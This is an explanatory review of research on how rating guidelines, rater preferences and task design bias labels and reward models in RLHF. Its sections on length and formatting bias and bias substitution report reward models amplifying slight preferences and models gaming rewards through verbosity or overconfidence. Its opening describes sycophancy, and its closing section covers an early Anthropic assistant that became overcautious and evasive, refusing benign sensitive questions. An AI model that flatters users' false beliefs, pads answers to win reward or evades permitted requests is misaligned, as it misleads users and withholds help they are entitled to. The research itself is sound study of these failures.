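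Their experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question with a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the claim that the direction of a reward bias predicts the direction of the change in behaviour. It doesn't confirm the size of the shift in the length example, because keeping the best of several answers is a different procedure from RLHF, and RLHF in practice only approximates the ideal optimum.

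### Where the additive model fails

In the model, a rule moves every rater's score by the same amount, but raters may read the rule differently. OpenAssistant's guidelines penalize "superfluous" details without defining the term. Suppose half the volunteers think the list of side effects in answer B is superfluous and take off 0.6, while the other half take off nothing. The shared error is the average deduction of 0.3, and each rater's difference from that average acts as independent error. Adding raters brings the average deduction closer to 0.3, an amount that no rater chose and the writers may never have intended.

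When a guideline is ambiguous, a majority vote picks the more popular reading, which may not be the one the requester wants. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, give the example of asking workers whether an image contains a dog without saying whether a wolf or a toy counts. A developer of self-driving cars and a toy shop would need different answers. Variation in the labels can alert a developer to a vague rule, but not to a precise rule that is wrong. According to *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), ambiguous or incomplete guidelines increase the variation between annotators.

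Some errors are shared by a group of raters but not by all of them. For example, raters at one firm may interpret a rule the same way because they had the same trainer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, doubling the size of each of the five clusters would raise this only to 49, while adding a sixth cluster of 200 would raise it to 57. Hiring from more firms therefore reduces the effect of errors specific to one firm, but not of an error in guidelines that every firm uses.

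The model also keeps the independent error fixed, although developers write guidelines in large part to reduce it. Suppose that raters without guidelines have an independent error of 1.0 and no shared error, and that guidelines halve the independent error to 0.5 but add a shared error of 0.3. The guidelines then make the average more accurate with up to eight raters per answer, but less accurate with nine or more. A reward model averages over the whole dataset, much like a very large panel, so guidelines can make it worse even if they improve nearly every individual label.

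That comparison favours raters without guidelines because it leaves out the tastes they share. Anthropic's raters, for example, tended to favour answers with broken links. If such shared tastes also caused an error of 0.3, the average rating would be more accurate with guidelines at every panel size. Whether detailed guidelines help a reward model therefore depends less on how much disagreement they remove than on whether they introduce a larger shared error than the one they replace.

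## How far do labels move when only the instructions change?

Nobody can read the guideline term off a single set of ratings, because every score contains it. But an experiment can measure how much the term differs between two documents. Researchers split raters at random into two groups, show both groups the same items, and give each group its own instructions. The true quality of the items is then identical in both groups, and if the groups are large enough, personal tastes and lapses average out. What remains is the gap between the two documents:

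$$\bar{y}_i^{(1)} - \bar{y}_i^{(2)} \approx g_i^{(1)} - g_i^{(2)}$$

The gap doesn't show which document is closer to the target or reveal any flaw that both share. Röttger and colleagues used this design for hate speech but reported how often raters agreed, not which way the labels moved. Most other experiments of this kind used tweets or photographs, so their results apply to AI answers only by analogy.

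### Examples that writers imitate

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 datasets that test how well programs understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the items, mostly questions, after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. They did not rate anything, so they resemble the contractors who wrote example answers for InstructGPT more than those who ranked answers.

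The researchers looked for the most common word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the items that workers wrote. In five datasets, it was more common in the workers' items than in the examples. For Quoref, which tests whether a program can tell who or what a passage refers to, "What is the name" appeared in about 36% of the examples in the instructions and about 59% of the finished questions.

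Some patterns are the normal way to ask a question. All three examples for one part of MC-TACO, a dataset about time, asked "how long" something took, and 87.6% of the workers' questions used that phrase. Few people would naturally ask "For how much time" instead. To separate habit from imitation, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions with the examples and 38% without, and "What is the name" in 32% with them and 8% without. Ten students are a small sample, and they may be more inventive than crowdworkers, but the difference is large for both phrases.

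The imitation also made the tests less informative. Workers wrote the training and test questions under the same instructions, so a model that relied on the pattern could still score well. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller language models on the full datasets, the models scored about 7% lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it. When they trained them only on questions with the pattern, the gap was about 25%. For larger models, the gaps were about 3% and 8%. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out ratings has the same problem if those ratings were made under the same guidelines as the training data.

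Raters can't copy an example's wording into answers that somebody else wrote. They might still favour answers that resemble the example, but a study of writers can't show whether they do.

### Judging features or judging the whole

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two labelling procedures that differ much as guidelines and rubrics do. They invented rules for office and school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in online forums. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal.

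Workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 2,000 photographs or short texts in each setting, with 20 workers per item under each procedure. One group, which never saw the rule, said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their judgment.

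The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. It was significant for 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of workers disagreed with the others about the features.

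Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the group that saw the rule knew more about the situation. They told a third group what the feature labels were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", and the gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether workers judged violation or compliance, or whether they gave their reasons before or after their verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, but not when they are describing a photograph.

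Part of the gap may arise because answering several questions gives workers more chances to make an error. If a worker wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, three questions will produce a false violation on about 14% of harmless items. This can't explain why workers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they hadn't seen the rule. However, that comparison isn't entirely fair, because workers who had just found no violation had little reason to pick any features.

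The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on both sets of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Those trained on the feature labels flagged too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as if random errors had been added to 20–40% of the labels, or 50–95% of the data had been thrown away.

A developer who turns guidelines into a rubric may therefore get different labels from the same criteria. For the painkiller question, raters might tick both "contains the necessary warnings" and "contains superfluous details" for answer B, yet weigh the two differently when they judge the answer as a whole. The experiment doesn't show which answer would gain, because its workers judged one item at a time, deciding whether it broke a ban. The results suggest that the effect would be greatest for answers that raters already disagree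 about.

### Whose reaction the rater has in mind

Röttger and colleagues mention racial bias in toxicity labels, which Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used dataset of tweets, and it flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans.

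They then tested whether instructions could reduce the bias in people's labels. Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five labels per tweet and different workers under each set of instructions. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to two questions: was the tweet offensive to them, and could it be offensive to anyone? One group received no extra information. Another saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group's instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For tweets in African American English, "yes" answers were distributed as follows:

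| Extra information | Offensive to the worker | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' answers about whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered their answers about whether it offended them. Since the instructions gave a fact about each tweet as well as advice on how to judge it, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. Sap and colleagues add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of the workers were white.

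Answers differed even more between the two questions than between the groups. Among workers given no extra information, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when the question was whether anyone might take offence, compared with 26.9% when it was whether they were offended themselves. The questions mean different things, so this gap isn't an error, but rating guidelines vary on the same point. In borderline cases, InstructGPT's raters chose the answer they would rather receive themselves, while OpenAssistant's volunteers had to set aside their personal beliefs. A rater judging an answer about ibuprofen will probably want more warnings if they imagine the most vulnerable person who might read it than if they think only of their own headache.

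### The same definitions in a different form

Labels can shift even when the written guidelines stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to five versions of a labelling task. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples of each. The same 3,000 tweets appeared in every version, with three labels per tweet, but the screens asked about them in different ways:

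| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by about seven percentage points in each column. Workers applied both labels least often when the questions shared a screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, workers applied each label less often when it came second, after up to 50 tweets. Fatigue is one possible reason. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which workers labelled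 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained on the five sets of labels differed less than the labels did. When tested on labels from all five versions, the classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77% to 80%. A shift in labels can have a modest effect on a model's overall accuracy, though accuracy might not show whether the model favors one kind of answer.

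These results suggest that an experiment on guidelines needs to keep the rating software the same. If two projects differ in both, a gap of a few points between their labels could come from either. Kern and colleagues also cite survey research showing that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. If the same is true of ratings of AI answers, guidelines should influence ratings of tone or caution more than ratings of factual accuracy.

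Larger changes to the form of a task can make people favour particular labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of asking how neighbouring sentences are connected, for instance whether the second describes a result of the first or adds to it. In one method, workers inserted a linking phrase such as "in addition" or "consequently". In the other, they turned one sentence into a question that the other answered, starting from a prompt such as "What is the result of". Ten workers labelled each of about 1,200 sentence pairs under each method, and the researchers converted the responses into the same set of labels.

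The two methods had at least one label in common for 88% of pairs, but each overproduced certain labels. On the roughly 600 pairs that trained annotators had also labelled, linking phrases led to more mistaken "result" labels than questions did (187 compared with 110) and fewer mistaken "contrast" labels (39 compared with 84). Some of this comes directly from the available wording. Workers often chose "despite this" because it fits most sentences, and the researchers had to count it as a concession rather than a contrast.

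In speeches from the European Parliament, 36% of the "conjunction" labels from the question method became "result" under the linking-phrase method. This shift came from many different workers, not just a few. Pyatkin and colleagues think the linking phrases probably gave the better labels here, because the list of questions had no prompt for a conclusion based on the speaker's own opinion. Combining the labels of ten workers couldn't correct this, since none of them had the right option.

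Pyatkin and colleagues did not assign workers to methods at random. The linking phrases came from 199 people and the questions from a separate group of 43, so some differences may be due to the people rather than the methods. The missing prompt is a more specific explanation, and rating forms could have similar gaps. If a form has a box for a missing warning but none for a needless one, raters can easily record the first complaint but not the second.

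### When instructions make little difference

Raters can share a document's bias only if they follow the document, and some experiments suggest that they often don't. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters given only a short definition of hate speech agreed with one another no more than raters giving their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The researchers take this as a sign that people with little instruction fall back on their own views.

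Longer instructions do not always solve this. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers mark medical instruments in 14,040 images from surgery. A third of the images came with minimal text instructions, a third with a longer text that added details, counterexamples and unusual cases, and a third with the longer text plus pictures.

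The longer text made no statistically significant difference. The number of severe errors, where a worker's marking did not overlap the correct one at all, rose by a median of 0.4% across the five groups of workers. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors by a median of 33.9%. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments.

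The longer text may have failed because workers didn't read it, already knew what it said, or couldn't apply a verbal description to a picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the success of the pictures shows that at least some workers looked at their instructions. The result fits the writing experiment by Parmar and colleagues, in which removing examples had a large effect. Examples may influence raters more than the rules around them, which would make a badly chosen example more harmful than a badly worded rule.

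Rädsch and colleagues measured accuracy on a task with a correct answer, so an extra paragraph about caution might still change which AI answers raters prefer. The professionals in the study made far fewer severe errors than the crowdworkers under every version of the instructions, so the choice of raters mattered more than the length of the instructions.

AI judges can also keep making the same errors after they get better instructions, even though nobody has to persuade them to read a long document. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes tests of nine language models on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive messages, each with its own definition. The models labeled messages first without extra guidance and then with improved prompts. The improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and rarely corrected those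 made with high confidence.

The researchers also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words. Models whose explanations were closer to the dataset's official definition labelled its messages more accurately. Like people given a short definition, the models apparently relied partly on a concept they already had.

The models still responded to definitions. When Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave them a definition from the wrong task, the models labeled fewer messages as toxic if the definition was narrower and more if it was broader. Instructions could change how readily a model applied a label overall, even though they often failed to correct its mistakes on particular messages. The models were about as confident under a wrong definition as under the right one, so a developer could not have detected the problem from their confidence. These experiments involved no human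 raters.

### Choices between two options

Searches found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned different guidelines to people comparing AI answers. In other tasks, changing the instructions often shifted labels by 5 to 20 percentage points. These shifts aren't directly comparable to the five-point tilt that nearly doubled the length of answers in the earlier calculation, because that tilt was in choices between two answers and most of these experiments asked for labels on single items. If new instructions make raters quicker to call any text offensive, the ratings of both texts in a pair may move together, and the choice between them may stay the same. Only a difference between the two texts' shifts would affect a preference.

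Some related work on ratings for AI changes something other than the instructions. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the wording of the requests varied.

The closest experiment on preferences uses a simple computer game instead of AI answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people two short paths that a vehicle could take across a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Participants learned these values before comparing any paths. They could reasonably judge a path by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions, which can differ because a vehicle may pick up a coin while driving away from the goal.

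In one test, only the question changed. Nine people in each group answered one of three versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards choosing the path with more points. The question about decision-making had a smaller, non-significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by the quality of the decisions. In a later version of the game with random events, a question carefully worded to draw attention to expected outcomes ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead moved people significantly towards judging the decisions.

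Training had a stronger effect. Each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, saw a worked example, and practised with feedback before making 50 choices. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the method they had learned. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another, the training still affected those who counted points but not those who judged decisions. The researchers suspect that judging decisions was too tiring to carry over. Guidelines taught with examples and feedback probably affect raters more like this training than like a change of question.

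The wording of a preference question also directly affected the behaviour of a trained system. When the researchers changed only the question in the original game, the reward functions they fitted to people's answers led to near-optimal play more often than those from the neutral question. However, each group had only nine people, and everyone knew the game's correct scores.

Raters may also rate differently depending on what they think their ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who thought their responses would affect a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they wanted. A single sentence about the purpose of the ratings could therefore change how people rate, even if the guidelines contained nothing about which answers to prefer.

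## Did rating guidelines teach models to write long, heavily formatted answers?

People who think guidelines made chatbots long-winded usually have a chain of causes in mind:

1. Guidelines stress completeness, for example by penalizing a missing fact or warning.
2. Raters can't easily check whether an answer is complete, so they take length, headings and lists as signs that it is.
3. The reward model learns that longer and more formatted answers tend to win.
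4. Training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model favours, further than any rater wanted.

Researchers have good evidence for the third and fourth steps in the case of length. They have also shown that raters favor long and formatted answers, but not that guidelines that call for completeness cause this preference. If raters prefer such answers anyway, the rest of the chain works just as well without the guidelines.

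### What OpenAI blamed and what its instructions required

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed being "often excessively verbose" among the model's limitations. It attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which means training a model past the point where a higher reward still goes with a better answer. OpenAI gave no measurements and did not describe the trainers' instructions, so the announcement doesn't establish whether rating guidelines caused their preference for longer answers.

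ChatGPT's training data included the InstructGPT dataset, converted into dialogue, and at least one version of the InstructGPT instructions discouraged overly long answers. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, where the examples of helpful behaviour include "not giving overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating information from the question. The instructions changed during the project, and the paper doesn't reproduce the version that raters used for the training data, so the rule may have come too late to affect ChatGPT. If those raters did have it, it wasn't enough to prevent long answers.

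Such a rule could fail because "overly long" has no fixed meaning, and a rater who dislikes rambling can still prefer a thorough answer to a brief one. The OpenAssistant and NVIDIA guidelines don't openly favour length either, but both penalize omissions, and fixing an omission takes more words.

The example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts from contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. These averages don't show that the contractors liked brevity, because some of the tasks needed only a word or two. Writing a long answer also takes more effort than choosing one, so the same person could write short answers and still reward length when rating.

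### How a slight preference doubled the length of answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length from the preference data through to RLHF. They trained reward models on three public sets of preference pairs, then used each model for RLHF. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer marked as preferred. RLCD contains no human judgments. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one under a prompt asking for good answers and the other under a prompt asking for bad ones.

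| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, human raters had only a slight preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. This is close to the 55% assumed in the earlier calculation of how training enlarges a bias. The reward model's bias toward length was much stronger. When it scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

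Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how the reward models scored each training pair over several rounds of training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, so the models had learned little from them. In most pairs with a wide gap, the longer answer was the preferred one. When a reward model scored the wrong answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. So a small number of easy pairs may have taught the models to rely on length.

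RLHF more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Among WebGPT answers of similar length, the reward barely rose. It rose more among Stack answers of similar length, probably because Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

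The researchers also replaced the reward model in RLHF with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models from ordinary RLHF did (56% compared with 58% on WebGPT, and 64% compared with 63% on RLCD). AI judges made these comparisons and may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the answers were even longer (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time.

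These experiments are also a rough check on the earlier calculation, which implies that tripling the penalty for departing from the starting model cuts the growth in length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38. The calculation therefore illustrates how a slight preference can have a large effect, but doesn't predict the size of the effect in practice.

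Correcting the preference pairs also had mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy on test pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers were shorter than before RLHF and the AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

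Newer ratings show a stronger preference for length. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed about 31,000 judgments by 227 people in MultiPref, a public dataset. Answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer won about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists, also won about 73% of comparisons with answers that had none.

Ferrara and colleagues then trained two models on these judgments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers grew by 96 tokens, or a third, in the smaller model and by 68 tokens, or 22%, in the larger one. But the share of answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, only rose from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger, which is within the variation between training runs. Raters favoured both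 features equally, but training amplified only length. The models may have learned to use Markdown before DPO, when they were trained to imitate the answers that most raters chose, but that doesn't explain why length kept growing.

### Are longer answers simply better?

Some long answers win because they contain something useful that the short ones lack. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't separate this from a bias that all raters share. In their model, rater $k$ adds a personal bonus $\theta_k$ to any answer that has a certain feature, such as being much longer than the other. If answer B has the feature and answer A does not, the chance that the rater prefers B is

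$$P_k(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A + \theta_k)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true qualities of the answers. Now raise every rater's bonus by 0.5 and lower the quality of every answer with the feature by 0.5. The two changes cancel out, and every predicted vote stays the same. With enough overlap between raters, the votes can reveal that one rater favours length more than another does, but not how much of their common preference is a mistake. The 73% in MultiPref could be all bias, all merit or any mixture of the two.

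*JudgmentBench* (2026) runs into the same difficulty. People's preferences identified the better output more often than chance, and the paper estimates that about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. It warns that this isn't necessarily a bias, because length and quality may be inherently linked.

A clearer test needs questions where extra length adds nothing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. The researchers had a language model write short correct solutions, incorrect ones, and wordy correct ones that averaged 477 words. Their standard is that wordiness should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, though the model may still take length into account. This standard is harder to apply to the painkiller question, where people disagree about whether the list of side effects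 is padding.

### A taste for formatting without guidelines

If guidelines were the main source of the preference for formatting, that preference should be weak among people who rate without them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from two such groups. One is visitors to LMArena, a website where anyone can ask a question and vote for one of two answers from unnamed models, with no guidelines on what to prefer. The other is the raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, who were told to follow their own opinions.

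Movva and colleagues wanted to discover what raters reward without having to guess it in advance. Their method has three steps:

- **Find the differences.** They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recurring components, then learns 32 ways in which paired answers in a dataset tend to differ. About four of them apply to any one pair.
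- **Put them into words.** A language model reads example pairs and writes a short description of each difference, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it also fits pairs that the model has not seen.
- **Relate them to votes.** A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in word count.

As a check, the researchers compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. In 60% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features the method found in that pair, compared with 33% for the same number of features picked at random from the others.

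On LMArena, Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Because the two answers appeared in random order, a formatted answer beat an equally long plain one about 60% of the time. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, so the bulleted version won about 74% of the time. The other datasets had similar features.

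Many people therefore favour formatted answers even without being instructed to. Guidelines like NVIDIA's, which favour formatting that makes an answer easier to read, may strengthen this preference, but they can't be its only source. The same seems to be true of length. Stack Exchange users choose for themselves what to upvote, and they favoured the longer answer more often than WebGPT's raters did, although the two groups were judging answers to different questions.

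These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and heavily formatted answers may have other qualities that people like. On LMArena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the better model may also use more Markdown. Differences between models can't explain the result for Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers to a prompt. But answers with bullet points may also give more practical advice, and emphasizing practical steps over general advice about mindset was associated with a 17-point higher win rate there.

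Earlier guidelines could also have shaped raters' taste indirectly. By 2025, many raters had probably used chatbots that answered in lists, and may have come to expect lists in a good answer. If so, the guidelines behind those chatbots influenced people who never read them. This is less likely to explain the Stack Exchange votes, since most probably predate ChatGPT, but those votes only show a preference for length.

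Movva and colleagues found that raters in the Community Alignment dataset were more divided over paragraphs versus lists than over any other feature they identified. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. A model that learns only the average preference, which favors lists, will give these people lists too, even if nothing in the guidelines is wrong.

### Do reward models exaggerate human taste?

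Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by varying the length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy of answers one at a time, with 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then gave the pairs to four reward models and three commercial AI judges.

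The human raters had almost no guidelines. In four of the five studies, their instructions were to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, choose the one they preferred and explain why. Even these few words might have made them notice formatting more.

The reward models preferred lists about as much as people did. They scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. These comparisons are better evidence of a preference for lists than a correlation in existing ratings, because the rewriting kept the content roughly the same.

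The gap was much wider for other features. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, and on 39.4% across all five features. On average, people slightly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models clearly favoured it (+0.36). For length, the reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, but often disagreed with people about which pairs those should be. The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

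To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The preference for jargon was therefore slight in the ratings but strong in the reward models, much like the preference for length in WebGPT.

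The researchers then retrained a reward model on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original model's preference for lists was already close to people's. Developers who assume that every preference for formatting is a bias can therefore introduce new errors.

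### What happens when training corrects only for length

Trying to correct a real bias can cause a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. They compared no penalty with two levels of penalty, and trained four models at each level. The heavier penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, and answers averaged 170 tokens with it and 204 without a penalty.

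The shorter answers were also more confident and less accurate. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the difference.

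Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model may favour several features that are only partly related to quality, such as length and a confident tone. If a developer stops one of them from raising the reward, training can still raise it through the others. In this case, the researchers point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, because caveats add length, and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. The model may have lost some accuracy simply because it had less room to recall relevant facts before answering, but that would be a reason for it to be less confident.

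Ferrara and colleagues found that correcting for length can increase formatting. They applied R-DPO, an existing length correction, at its published strength to their smaller model. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length, but 70% contained Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. At a quarter of that strength, answers stayed close to their original length, but the model now underrated the longer answer in pairs that differed in length. This fits earlier findings, cited in *One Bias After Another*, that length corrections often overcorrect.

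Developers may not notice any of this, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. People or earlier models wrote those answers, and the new bias may appear only in the newly trained model's answers. To find it, a developer has to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a model's answers, and then measure other features as well as length.

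A single figure can make a correction for length bias look more successful than it is. When Lamparth and colleagues applied one published correction to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. They also surveyed 30 published papers on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

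Adding a rule against long answers to the guidelines could cause the same problem. Raters who follow the rule would favour shorter answers, and cutting caveats is often the easiest way to shorten an answer. The reward model might then learn to favour confidence as well as brevity. This is only a prediction, because Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward, not the guidelines. A developer could test it by measuring confidence and accuracy before and after adding the rule.

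## Did rating guidelines teach models to hedge and evade?

A model that seems too cautious may be doing any of three things. If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, the model could:

- evade the question ("I can't answer medical questions");
- add a caveat ("Yes, but talk to a doctor first");
- express uncertainty ("I think so, but I'm not sure").

An evasive answer tells the user nothing. A caveat adds a warning, often to an answer that is almost certainly right. An expression of uncertainty is about the answer itself and is useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. A refusal is not always evasive, since a model that won't help with a burglary but explains why has engaged with the request.

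Guidelines can push hedging and evasion in different directions. Volunteers who follow OpenAssistant's rules mark an answer down for lacking a warning, which encourages caveats, but they rank an admission of ignorance below a correct answer.

Counting disclaimers would blur the difference between hedging and evading. When Bai and colleagues asked Anthropic's 2022 assistant who the most beautiful person is, it gave an evasive reply, saying that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters. Its reply about whether two men should be allowed to marry opened with a similar disclaimer but was not evasive, because it went on to say that all US states allow same-sex marriage and that 60% of Americans support it.

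### How Anthropic's assistant became evasive

Anthropic collected ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. On the harmlessness task, raters chose the more harmful of two answers, and the reward model learned to score the other one higher.

Many early models trained on these ratings gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Helpfulness is harder to learn, since a model can probably score very well on a harmful request just by recognizing it as harmful and replying "I can't answer that." When the researchers tracked one model through training, its harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range found in the raters' data, while its helpfulness scores stayed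 in the ordinary range.

The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But raters had steered every conversation towards the more harmful answer, so beyond the opening exchange, the ratings taught the model what to avoid but not what an excellent reply would look like. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

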